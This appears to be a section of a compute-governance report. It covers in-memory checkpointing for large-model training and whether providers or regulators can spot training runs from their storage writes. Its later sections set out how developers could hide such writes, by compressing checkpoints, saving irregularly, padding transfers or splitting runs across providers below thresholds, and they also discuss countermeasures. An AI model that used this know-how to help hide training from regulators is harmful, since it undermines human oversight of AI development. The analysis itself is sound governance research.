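A checkpoint in a server's own memory survives a software crash, but not the loss of the server. Each server can therefore also hold a copy of another server's shard. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gemini*, describe an early system that does this, built at Rice University and Amazon and unrelated to Google's Gemini models. With two copies of each shard, it works like this:

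1. When training starts, Gemini divides the servers into pairs.
2. At every training step, each server copies its shard of the weights and optimizer state into its own main memory and sends a second copy to its partner.
3. If the training software crashes but the servers survive, each server reloads its shard from its own memory.
4. If a server dies, its replacement fetches the lost shard from the partner over the network. The other servers reload their own shards from the same step, so that all the parts match.

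Each server keeps the last complete copy until the next one is finished, so a failure during copying still leaves a usable checkpoint. This takes a lot of memory, but servers usually have enough. Wang and colleagues trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 16 servers with eight GPUs each. Its checkpoint took up 9.4 GB per GPU, or 75 GB per server. Two copies of two shards would fill about 300 GB of each server's 1,152 GB of main memory.

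The copies travel over the network the servers use for training, so they could slow training down. Gemini measures network use during the first 20 or so steps to find when the network is idle, then sends the copies in small pieces at those times. The receiving GPU has little spare memory, so it moves one piece to main memory while the next arrives. In a test with a 40-billion-parameter model, sending the whole copy at the start of each step made steps 10.1 percent longer. Sending small pieces without overlapping their arrival with the move to main memory made steps 3.5 percent longer, and the full method had almost no effect.

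For the 100-billion-parameter model, copying the 1.2 TB of state took less than 3 seconds of a 62-second step. Writing it to the shared storage in the test, at 2.5 GB per second, would take about eight minutes.

Wang and colleagues report that Gemini cut the average time wasted per failure by a factor of more than 13, from about 20 minutes when saving to shared storage as often as its bandwidth allowed to about 93 seconds. These figures cover only the lost work and the time to save and load checkpoints. Detecting the failure, preparing the copies for loading and restarting the software took another 7 minutes, and waiting for a new server could bring that to 12. With detection and restarting included for both methods, a software failure wastes about 9 minutes with Gemini and 25 without it, roughly a threefold improvement.

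Gemini can't recover from memory if both servers in a pair fail together. If two of 16 servers fail at random, the chance that they are a pair is 1 in 15, so Gemini can recover from memory 93.3 percent of the time. If three fail, this drops to 80 percent. Two random failures are less likely to hit the same pair in a larger cluster, and with 1,000 servers the chance is only 0.1 percent.

Pairing also works better than arranging the servers in a ring, where each sends its copy to the next. Of the six ways two of four servers can fail, two destroy both copies of a shard if the servers are paired, and four do so in a ring.

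Failures are not always random, because servers that share a switch or a power supply can fail together. The recovery software can also remove several servers at once. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, when ByteDance can't quickly find the faulty machine, it replaces a whole group of machines that work closely together, even though usually only one or two are faulty. If a server's backup were in the same group, the run would lose both copies of that server's state. ByteDance therefore puts each server's backup outside the groups that server belongs to.

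ByteDance's system saves checkpoints to main memory and local drives at every step and slows training by less than 0.9 percent. In a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, up to 97 percent of the time went to productive training. Avoiding remote storage also removes a source of failures. ByteDance recorded 1,104 errors in its remote file system over three months, about 2 percent of all training incidents.

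### Recovering from a healthy replica

Data-parallel replicas already hold identical copies of the weights, but many runs divide the optimizer state among the replicas to save memory, so each piece, or shard, of it exists only once. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds lost weights from healthy replicas and copies only the optimizer shards to another server's memory. In tests on up to 512 GPUs and models of up to 65 billion parameters, spare servers took over in about 40 seconds, and the run lost at most one step.

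Checkpointless training goes further by keeping at least two complete sets of optimizer state on the accelerators. Amazon added it to HyperPod, its managed service for training clusters, in December 2025. According to AWS's *In-process recovery and checkpointless training*, if a failure occurs while the accelerators are computing predictions or gradients, the healthy replicas return to the start of the step and send their state to the replacement. If it occurs during the weight update, the healthy replicas finish the update and then send the new state. The run loses no completed step in either case.

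The second set of optimizer state takes up about as much accelerator memory as one full checkpoint. For a 70-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs, that is about 980 GB, or 3.8 GB per GPU. An 80 GB GPU has room for this, but on a small cluster each GPU must hold more.

Viswanathan, in *Checkpointless training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, reports that recovery took 80 to 93 percent less time than with ordinary checkpoints. A repost of the full article, HKU SPACE's *Checkpointless training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, gives the individual results:

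| GPUs | Model | Ordinary recovery | Checkpointless recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Llama 3 70B, fine-tuning | 5 min 10 s | 50 s |
| 256 | Llama 3 70B, initial training | 4 min 52 s | 47 s |
| 2,304 | Amazon internal model | 15–30 min | under 2 min |

Amazon took these measurements on its own product, and only part of the gain comes from copying state between replicas. HyperPod also sets up network connections faster, keeps training data in memory, and avoids restarting healthy processes. AWS's *Introducing checkpointless and elastic training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* says that Amazon trained its latest Nova models this way on tens of thousands of accelerators, but it gives no recovery times for those runs.

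The name "checkpointless" is misleading, because HyperPod still loads a checkpoint from storage if it can't recover from a healthy replica, for example when several servers fail at once. A developer who never saved one would then have nothing to load. Amazon's earlier in-memory product also uses storage, keeping checkpoints mainly in the servers' memory and periodically backing them up to S3, Amazon's object store, according to AWS News Feed's *Accelerate your model training with managed tiered checkpointing on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025).

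*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published test, in which Meta divided about 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. If a GPU fails, only its replica stops, and the other 11 continue training.

When the repaired replica returns, it catches up within a single step while the others keep training. The healthy replicas' weights don't change while they compute their gradients, so the returning replica can copy the state from the end of the previous step. It then contributes a gradient of zero and receives the other replicas' gradients. All 12 replicas apply the same update and are identical again.

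At this scale, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes. If each failure stopped the whole cluster for 10 minutes, only 44 percent of the time would go to training. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that their method raises this to 80 percent. In each 18-minute interval, training would stop for 3 minutes, run on 11 replicas for 7 minutes, and run on all 12 for 8 minutes.

That estimate seems to assume fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. In the experiment, the failure stopped training for about three minutes, and the replica's return stopped it for another 100 seconds. With those figures, the result would be about 72 percent, still far better than 44 percent.

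Even so, one of Meta's replicas writes its full state to persistent storage every 100 steps in case the whole system has to restart. At about 20 seconds per step, that is about every 33 minutes. The tested model had several trillion parameters. At 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a two-trillion-parameter model would be 28 TB.

Google has also used redundant copies of a run's state in memory to recover from failures, according to HackerNoon's *Gemini A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models Training Infrastructure*, a repost from Google's first Gemini report. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a later system that continues with fewer chips after a local failure. Each such failure stops training for tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and training then runs at about 97 percent of full speed during the repair.

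Some other methods need even less copying but cover fewer failures. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) keeps the training state in memory that outlives the training process, so a new process on the same GPU can carry on from it. In tests on up to 72 GPUs, this was 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpointing systems it was compared with. It works only if the hardware is still usable, and otherwise *Leto* relies on ordinary checkpoints.

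*All is Not Lost* (2025) presents CheckFree, which keeps no copy of the training state. If the servers holding one group of layers fail, it replaces those layers with a weighted average of the layers on either side, and further training corrects the error. This doesn't restore the lost state exactly, and it fails if two neighboring groups are lost together.

### Failures that still need global storage

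A run needs a global checkpoint if it loses every copy of some shard. This can happen when a switch or power fault disables both servers in a pair. A site-wide power cut erases all main and accelerator memory. Copies on the servers' own drives can survive it, but nobody can use them until the site is running again. Meta spread its replicas over four buildings, so some could survive the loss of one building, but not an outage that affected all four.

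After an undetected error, the copies survive but are wrong. A faulty chip can produce an incorrect result without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. The replicas average their gradients, so one bad gradient changes the weights on every replica. A system that copies its state at every step will then overwrite its last good copy within a minute or so. A software bug can spread in the same way.

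Finding such an error can take much longer than a minute. On a run with about 32,000 GPUs, Meta traced 37 of 678 unexpected interruptions to numerical problems, and some investigations took several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values. Google reports that on earlier runs, finding the faulty machines could take many hours, and engineers had to repeat many training steps. *Gemini 2.5* describes a quicker method that immediately repeats any suspicious step and compares the results. This should reduce the need for old checkpoints, but only for errors that make a step look suspicious.

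Developers could keep only a few older checkpoints in memory. In tests of the Gemini system, each additional checkpoint would take up 150 GB per server if each shard had two copies. A day of hourly checkpoints would need 3.6 TB per server, about three times the available main memory.

A planned move to another cluster also usually goes through global storage, because the tenant gives up the old servers and everything in their memory. The same is true if a developer pauses a run to let someone else use the machines. In principle, the old cluster could send the run's state directly to the new one, but only if both were available at the same time.

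### Other reasons to write

Developers also save checkpoints for reasons other than hardware failure. Training sometimes becomes unstable, and the model's errors suddenly increase. The developer may then return to a full checkpoint from before the problem and skip the examples that seem to have caused it. As with silent corruption, the latest copy doesn't help if it already contains the damage.

Software changes also cause many restarts. Code and data adjustments made up 17.3 percent of the incidents in ByteDance's three-month record. Engineers sometimes go back several steps to check that the new code gives exactly the same results as the old. A recent copy on the servers may be enough for this.

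Evaluation and release need only the weights. A developer can send the weights to the evaluation servers without storing them, but has to save the finished model somewhere. A run that very rarely writes full checkpoints might therefore still write smaller, weights-only ones, and these could cause more of the bursts in the storage records than the full checkpoints do.

### The cost of writing rarely

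Suppose first that each server in a run keeps its own checkpoint, with no copy on another server. Lockwood cites Meta's finding that only about 5 percent of failures destroy a server's local checkpoint. If failures occur every 3.1 hours, as on Llama 3's cluster, the run would need the global copy about every 62 hours (3.1 / 0.05).

On average, it comes halfway between two global checkpoints. The share of training time lost is therefore about

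loss = interval / (2 × 62 hours)

not counting the time to restart. This gives 0.8 percent with hourly global checkpoints, 5 percent with six-hourly ones and 19 percent with daily ones. On a 16,000-GPU cluster, 19 percent is equivalent to leaving more than 3,000 GPUs idle, so the developer has a strong reason to write more than once a day.

With peer copies, the run can recover from the loss of a single server. It needs the global checkpoint only if it also loses the copy on the partner server, which independent failures would almost never cause. Llama 3's cluster had about 2,000 servers, so if it lost one every 62 hours, any particular server would fail about once in 127,000 hours. If a replacement takes 12 minutes to arrive, the chance that the partner fails in that time is about 1 in 600,000.

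The main risk is a fault that hits both servers at once, and how often that happens depends on the equipment and on where the developer puts the copies. The table shows what happens if 10 percent or 1 percent of server losses also destroy the partner's copy. These percentages are illustrative, although ByteDance's engineers also used 1 percent in a simulation, for switch failures that remove up to 32 servers. The last column gives the number of bursts over Llama 3's 54 days.

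| Interval between global checkpoints | Time lost, no peer copies | Time lost, 10% also destroy the partner's copy | Time lost, 1% also destroy the partner's copy | Bursts in 54 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 0.08% | 0.01% | 1,296 |
| 6 hours | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 216 |
| 1 day | 19% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 54 |

With well-placed peer copies, daily global checkpoints have less overhead than hourly ones without peer copies. Even weekly checkpoints would have an overhead of only about 1.4 percent in the 1 percent case.

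This leaves out silent corruption, which peer copies can't fix. Numerical problems caused 5.5 percent of the interruptions on Meta's 32,000-GPU run, slightly more than the share Lockwood cites for lost servers. At Llama 3's failure rate, such problems would occur about every 56 hours. If one in five forced the developer to return to a global checkpoint, a run with daily checkpoints would lose about another 4 percent of its training time, plus the work done between the error and its discovery. For a developer with good peer copies, corruption may therefore be a better reason to write regularly to storage than hardware failure.

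Frequent writes also slow training very little when they happen in the background, which may be why actual intervals are so much shorter than these calculations require. Gemini writes to remote storage every three hours and Meta's design about every 33 minutes, while the median interval in VAST's 2026 telemetry was 10 minutes. Han and colleagues' system combines frequent records of changes with occasional base checkpoints, and it too uses remote storage, alongside local memory and other servers' memory.

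### What remains in the storage records

In-memory recovery reduces the number of bursts but not their size. A full checkpoint of Llama 3 405B is 5.7 TB whether the run writes it every hour or once a day. Writing it at 50 GB per second produces a burst of just under two minutes. An observer can still estimate the model's size from each burst, but has fewer bursts to average.

The daily total falls much more, from 136 TB with hourly checkpoints to 5.7 TB with daily ones. Averaged over a day, 5.7 TB is only 66 MB per second, which could easily be lost in ordinary traffic. A provider would probably miss the run if it kept only daily averages, but could still see the burst in per-minute measurements.

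Recognizing a rhythm also takes longer. Hourly checkpoints produce 24 bursts in a day, while daily ones take 24 days, by which time a 54-day run would be almost half finished. This delay matters more if the provider is supposed to identify a large run during training than if a regulator only checks the records afterwards.

Restarts also become harder to see. A replacement server that gets its state from another server doesn't read a checkpoint from global storage, so most failures no longer cause the burst of reads that helps distinguish training from other work. But quick recovery makes the remaining writes more regular, because a run that recovers in two minutes and loses at most one step stays almost on schedule.

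A run may still make some smaller writes at every step. Meta's system updates one small file each step to record which training data each GPU has reached, so that a returning replica can resume at the right point. If that file were on the provider's storage, a request log would show a write about every 20 seconds, even if full checkpoints were a day apart.

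## How easily can the remaining writes be hidden?

A developer can make checkpoint writes much harder to recognize without slowing training much, because a training step doesn't depend on saving the previous one. Published methods can shrink a full checkpoint to half or a third of its usual size, and slower or less regular writes can defeat a detector that looks for evenly spaced bursts. The total volume is harder to hide. A checkpoint that doesn't go to the provider's storage must either stay on the training servers or cross the provider's network.

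Engineers developed nearly all of these methods to save time and money, so a provider could lose the signal even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

### Compressing a full checkpoint

Lossless compression, which lets software recover every number exactly, reduces the size of checkpoints only slightly. NVIDIA fine-tuned two small models for 50 steps and compressed their checkpoints. The 16-bit weights shrank by a factor of up to 1.48, but Adam's two 32-bit averages, which filled most of the checkpoint, shrank by a factor of only 1.06 to 1.11. The whole checkpoint shrank by a factor of 1.14 to 1.18. If Llama 3 405B's checkpoint shrank by a factor of 1.18, it would fall from 5.7 to 4.8 TB. An observer who assumed 14 bytes per parameter would then estimate 344 billion parameters, 15 percent too few.

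The averages compress poorly because most of their bits are nearly random. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that holds its digits. Most numbers in a model have similar scales, so a compressor can give the common exponents short codes, but it can barely shorten the fractions. A BF16 number has 8 bits of exponent and 7 of fraction, while a 32-bit number has 8 and 23. NVIDIA's compressor saved about 5 of the 16 bits in each weight. Saving the same 5 bits from a 32-bit number would shrink it by a factor of only about 1.19, and the compressor did worse than that because it has no special mode for 32-bit numbers.

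More compact formats leave even less to compress. Heilper and Singer (2025), in *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, reduced an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B to 83 percent of its size and found that 4-bit values hardly compress. Still, some tenants will routinely compress their checkpoints. PyTorch describes an extension to its Distributed Checkpoint library that does this with zstd, a common compression program.

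Lossy compression, which rounds the numbers, works much better on the averages but can disturb training. Adam calculates each update by dividing the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient. If rounding changes a very small average squared gradient from 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, the update is half as large as it should be.

In *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this on a million parameters from OPT-125M, a small language model. For 2,469 of them, an ordinary 8-bit format made the next update wrong by more than 1 percent of the learning rate (the setting that scales each update). The largest error was 12.9 percent. Their own 8-bit method checks each parameter and stores its exact averages if rounding them would produce an error above 1 percent for any likely gradient.

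This made the averages about 70 percent smaller and roughly halved the whole checkpoint. After 100 further training steps, OPT-125M's average loss (the model's prediction error) was within 0.00015 of the loss without compression. For the image model ResNet-18, the difference was up to 0.009. Encoding OPT-125M's averages took 15 seconds on an H100, compared with 2 seconds to save them uncompressed. Llama 3 405B had only about 25 million parameters per GPU, a fifth as many as OPT-125M, so encoding each GPU's averages might take about three seconds.

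A checkpoint that usually takes 14 bytes per parameter would take about 8.4 if it stored its averages this way, and an observer who assumed 14 would estimate the model at 60 percent of its true size. A separate weights-only export would reveal the mistake. For Llama 3 405B, the full checkpoint would be 3.4 TB and a 16-bit export would be 0.81 TB. Since the checkpoint is 4.2 times as large and the export uses 2 bytes per parameter, the observer could correctly infer that the checkpoint uses 8.4.

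Some methods reportedly compress checkpoints far more. *ExCP* (Li, Chen and colleagues) describes a method that compresses the differences between neighboring checkpoints and shrinks the weights and averages together. It reports nearly lossless performance, and the method has reached a compression factor of 70. But *BitSnap* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that such aggressive compression can make the loss jump when training resumes, and that recovering can take hundreds or thousands of steps. A developer who expects never to need the checkpoint might accept that risk, but could also just save less often.

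### Saving only what changed

A run can also save one full checkpoint and then record only the changes. This works well for 16-bit weights, because most updates are too small to change the rounded value. Peng and colleagues found that only 15 percent of the 16-bit weights in GPT-2 Medium changed in one step. Their system stores one bit per weight to mark whether it changed, and the new 2-byte value if it did. At 15 percent, this takes 0.125 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.425 bytes per weight instead of 2, a reduction of nearly five times. The reduction approaches its maximum of 16 times when almost no weights change.

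The 16-bit weights take up only 2 of the usual 14 bytes per parameter, though, so removing them would shrink a full checkpoint by just 14 percent. Peng and colleagues round the rest of the state, including the master weights, and report that this only halves its size. When they resumed training GPT-2 Medium from rounded optimizer state, the loss differed by about 4.5 percent. At best, the two methods together would reduce the checkpoint to about 6 bytes per parameter.

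An earlier checkpoint does little to help compress the average gradient. At each step, Adam typically keeps 90 percent of the old average and adds a tenth of the new gradient, so less than a billionth of the old average remains after 200 steps. The average squared gradient changes more slowly, typically keeping 99.9 percent per step, so 82 percent of the old value remains after 200 steps. *An Efficient Compression of Deep Neural Network Checkpoints* (Kim and Belyaev, 2025) uses the previous checkpoint to help compress both weights and optimizer state, but it also discards and rounds some values, so recovery is only nearly lossless.

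Change-only saves can leave their own trace, because the files shrink as training stabilizes. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (Waddington and Constantinescu, 2025) studied weights saved during six open training runs. In a sample from BLOOM, the compressed changes fell from about 40 percent of the size of the weights early in training to less than 10 percent near the end. A provider might recognize a long series of slowly shrinking files, but it couldn't calculate the model's size from them without a full save.

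Some change-only systems aim to save more often, not to write less. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (2025) presents LowDiff, which saves compressed gradients that training has already produced. *LayerCheck* reports tests in which LowDiff wrote 19 TB over 1,692 steps of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. Saving a full checkpoint every nine steps would have produced about the same volume, and most large runs save far less often.

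### Saving part of the model

*LLMTailor* describes a tool that assembles a complete checkpoint from several partial ones. In one test, a run alternated between saving the odd-numbered layers and the even-numbered layers. This halved the total checkpoint volume for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and after a restart they finished with the same loss as before. In another test, the run saved the first two and last two layers at every checkpoint and the others less often. This cut the volume for Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of 4.3. The final loss rose by 0.01 to 0.02, and scores on medical and general-knowledge tests went up for one model and mostly down for the other.

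With alternating layers, each save of the 8-billion-parameter model was about 56 GB, which at 14 bytes per parameter looks like a 4-billion-parameter model. An observer who noticed that successive saves contained different files could add two together to estimate the model's size correctly. A restart would also help the observer, because the run has to read a complete set of layers.

The system in *LayerCheck* is harder to recognize because it has no fixed schedule. It saves a layer once that layer's weights have changed by about 0.1 percent since the last save, or after 1,000 steps at the latest. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this produced 277 saves at irregular times, averaging 4.4 GB. After three simulated failures, the final loss was within 0.54 percent of the loss in an uninterrupted run.

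The method in *LayerCheck* wrote 1.2 TB in total, 150 times less than saving everything at every step, but as much as an ordinary run would write by saving a full checkpoint every 150 steps. Compared with normal practice, the method mostly replaces a few large bursts with many small ones. Most layers of a language model are the same size, so the same file sizes would recur, and an observer could still add up the bytes. The reduction might also be smaller in initial training, where weights change faster than in the fine-tuning runs that *LayerCheck* covers.

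| Method | Tested on | Reduction in volume | Effect on resumed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless compression (NVIDIA) | Two small models | 1.14 to 1.18 times | None |
| Changes in 16-bit weights, with rounded optimizer state (Peng and colleagues) | GPT-2 Medium | Up to 16 times for weights, 2 times for the rest | Loss changed by about 4.5% |
| Checked 8-bit averages (Zhang and colleagues) | OPT-125M, ResNet-18 | About 2 times | Very small over 100 steps |
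| Alternating layers (*LLMTailor*) | 7 and 8 billion parameters | 2 times | Same final loss |
| Selected layers (*LLMTailor*) | 8 billion parameters | 4.3 times | Loss up by 0.01 |
| Layers that have changed (*LayerCheck*) | 7 billion parameters | 150 times, compared with full saves at every step | Loss within 0.54% |

These reductions don't simply multiply, because a run that already trains with 8-bit averages has little left to round and its checkpoint compresses less. Among the training methods described earlier, the most compact full checkpoint needs about 5 bytes per parameter, which would still be 2 TB for Llama 3 405B. The tests in the table used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the effect on a frontier training run is uncertain.

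### Changing the timing and size of the writes

A slower drain lowers the peak write rate but not the total amount written, and a run with good in-memory copies could slow the drain a great deal. If the run spread one 5.7 TB checkpoint over a whole day, at 66 MB per second, it would lose an average of 36 hours of work in a failure that required the global copy. If such a failure happened only once in 6,200 hours, the run would lose about 0.6 percent of its time, compared with 0.2 percent for a quick daily drain.

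A provider that counts each account separately would still see the total. But a steady 66 MB per second could be logs, results or prepared data, so the volume would no longer be good evidence of training.

Irregular timing defeats a test for a fixed period, and it would also defeat Lockwood's method, which groups bursts by the similarity of their spacing. But it doesn't change the size of each full checkpoint, so an observer could instead look for repeated bursts of the same size.

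Irregular saves also waste more work, since a failure is more likely to happen during a long interval than a short one. A run that saves every 60 minutes loses 30 minutes of work per failure on average. If the intervals alternate between 20 and 100 minutes, the average loss is 43 minutes, even though the run saves just as often. The extra loss matters little if the run can recover from most failures using other copies.

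Adding meaningless data can blur the size of the bursts, but it makes a model look larger, so it wouldn't help a developer trying to stay below a size limit. Liu and colleagues cite two methods of disguising which web page someone is visiting, which increase traffic by 18 and 31 percent. The same increases would add 1.0 or 1.8 TB to Llama 3 405B's checkpoint, making the model look as if it had about 480 or 530 billion parameters. Varying the amount of extra data could hide the fact that the bursts are equal, but would use more bandwidth and storage.

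### Storing checkpoints somewhere else

A tenant can avoid the provider's storage by sending checkpoints to another company, but the provider would see several terabytes leaving its network. Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to produce little internet traffic, so regular transfers of this size would stand out. They wouldn't prove that anything was wrong, since developers have ordinary reasons to move checkpoints. ByteDance's testing clusters, for example, often fetch them from another data center.

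If checkpoints stay on the training servers' own drives, they don't appear in the network records either, and the tenant might copy out only the finished weights. Llama 3 405B's weights take up 0.81 TB at 16 bits per parameter and about 0.2 TB at 4 bits. A provider might therefore see a single transfer from a two-month training run.

### Can disguise only add activity?

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic about detecting disguised training. They consider developers who split or alter their workloads to avoid regulation, much as people split bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Their classifier has thresholds for total computation, computation per second, and the bandwidth between servers. It labels a workload as training if it exceeds all three thresholds, and as potential training if it exceeds one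 or two.

They argue that a disguise can only add activity. A developer can generate fake internet traffic to make training look like running a public chatbot, but the training still needs the same computation and bandwidth. If the thresholds are too low for anyone to train a frontier model below them, no disguise can hide a frontier training run from the classifier.

The argument is strongest for computation, because every training step requires a certain amount of arithmetic. It is weaker for bandwidth. Seferis and Fist themselves cite experiments in which separate groups of servers trained small models about as well while exchanging updates about 500 times less often than usual. The need for bandwidth therefore depends on the training method.

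The classifier also flags many workloads other than training. Seferis and Fist suggest a computation threshold of 10²⁴ operations. At the speeds used earlier, ten thousand accelerators would pass that in about three days, whether they were training a model or running one to answer questions. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because few customers operate at this scale and an inspector could investigate each case.

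The argument fails for storage because training can continue without any writes. Saving less often only means that more training progress is lost in a failure, and good in-memory copies keep that loss small. No threshold for writes could therefore be low enough to catch every large run. Although large, regular writes are evidence that a tenant is training a model, their absence is very weak evidence that it isn't.

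### Moving a run between providers

Splitting a run between providers can make state transfers unavoidable. In the simplest case Seferis and Fist describe, a developer trains in successive parts, each below the reporting threshold, and passes the partly trained weights from one account or provider to the next. The second provider's servers need those weights to continue the run, so the weights have to cross the network even if the developer saves no other checkpoints.

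Training Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Dividing the run into four parts would keep each below the European threshold of 10²⁵ and require three transfers of a full checkpoint, 17 TB in total. Keeping each part below 10²⁴ would take about 40 parts and 39 transfers, which would raise the total to 220 TB.

The developer could send only the 16-bit weights, which would cut each transfer from 5.7 to 0.81 TB. *LLMTailor* warns that leaving out the optimizer state can cause sudden jumps or noisy updates when training resumes. But Adam rebuilds its average of the gradient within a few dozen steps and its average of the squared gradient within a few thousand, while Llama 3's training took nearly a million steps. A developer could probably tolerate a few of these disruptions, so a provider shouldn't count on seeing a full checkpoint.

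Downloading the finished Llama 3 405B also transfers 0.81 TB, so a transfer of that size isn't suspicious in itself. It becomes better evidence if one provider records the data leaving as a large job ends, and another records the same amount arriving just before a similar job starts. The providers would have to share these records or report them to a regulator. Seferis and Fist assume some sharing of this kind, but say it only partly exists today.

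Their own check for successive workloads adds up the computation from all of one customer's possible training jobs and flags the customer if the total is too high. It doesn't use the transfers. A developer could evade it by using several identities, and it could wrongly flag a laboratory with a hundred unrelated small runs. Transfer records would help with both problems, since unrelated runs don't need to pass their state to one another.

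Running the parts at the same time would be far more visible. Even if the providers' clusters exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, Llama 3 405B would need about 1,900 exchanges. Each cluster would send 0.81 TB per exchange, or about 1.5 PB over the whole run.

### Requiring developers to declare checkpoints

A regulator could make missing writes informative by requiring developers to save and declare checkpoints, an idea Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. The developer would send the regulator each checkpoint's hash, a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but it prevents the developer from secretly replacing the file later. If a developer declared a 5.7 TB checkpoint and the provider's storage received nothing that day, the developer would have to explain where the file was.

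Keeping the files would be cheap. One checkpoint a day over 54 days of Llama 3 training comes to about 307 TB. Storing them all for a month would cost about $43,000 at NVIDIA's assumed price of 14 cents per gigabyte. That is less than the cost of renting 16,384 GPUs for one hour, which is about $72,000 at NVIDIA's assumed rate of $4.40 per GPU.

Checking that the declarations are true would be much harder. A hash proves that a file hasn't changed, but not that the declared training produced it. The developer could save the right volume of random numbers, and the storage records would look the same. An inspector would therefore need to re-run some of the training between two successive checkpoints on trusted computers, as Scher and Thiergart propose, and compare the results. The inspector would also need the training data and the code.

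A developer might also design code or data specifically to pass a check that repeats part of the training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an unsolved problem, and researchers still need tests that would detect it.

The rule would also have to specify what a checkpoint contains. An inspector can't repeat training exactly from rounded averages or from layers saved at different times. The developer would have to save full, exact checkpoints for inspection, or the regulator would have to decide how far the inspector's results could differ from the developer's, and a generous allowance would make cheating easier.

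Finally, the regulator would need to detect undeclared computing. A developer could declare one run honestly and carry out another on the same machines. Baker and colleagues therefore propose using measurements such as power to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centers, and looking separately for hidden data centers. A provider could compare declarations with its billing records and with signs of training in GPU counters or electricity use. Any customer with enough accelerator-hours for a large run would have to declare checkpoints or show that it was doing something else.

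*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could eventually produce verifiable reports of how much computation a training run used. These reports would be trustworthy only if the chips could resist tampering by skilled attackers, possibly including governments. Developers would also want assurance that the chips didn't leak their trade secrets. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around such technical checks until research has made substantial progress. In the meantime, they suggest relying on people, for example through whistleblower programs and staff interviews.
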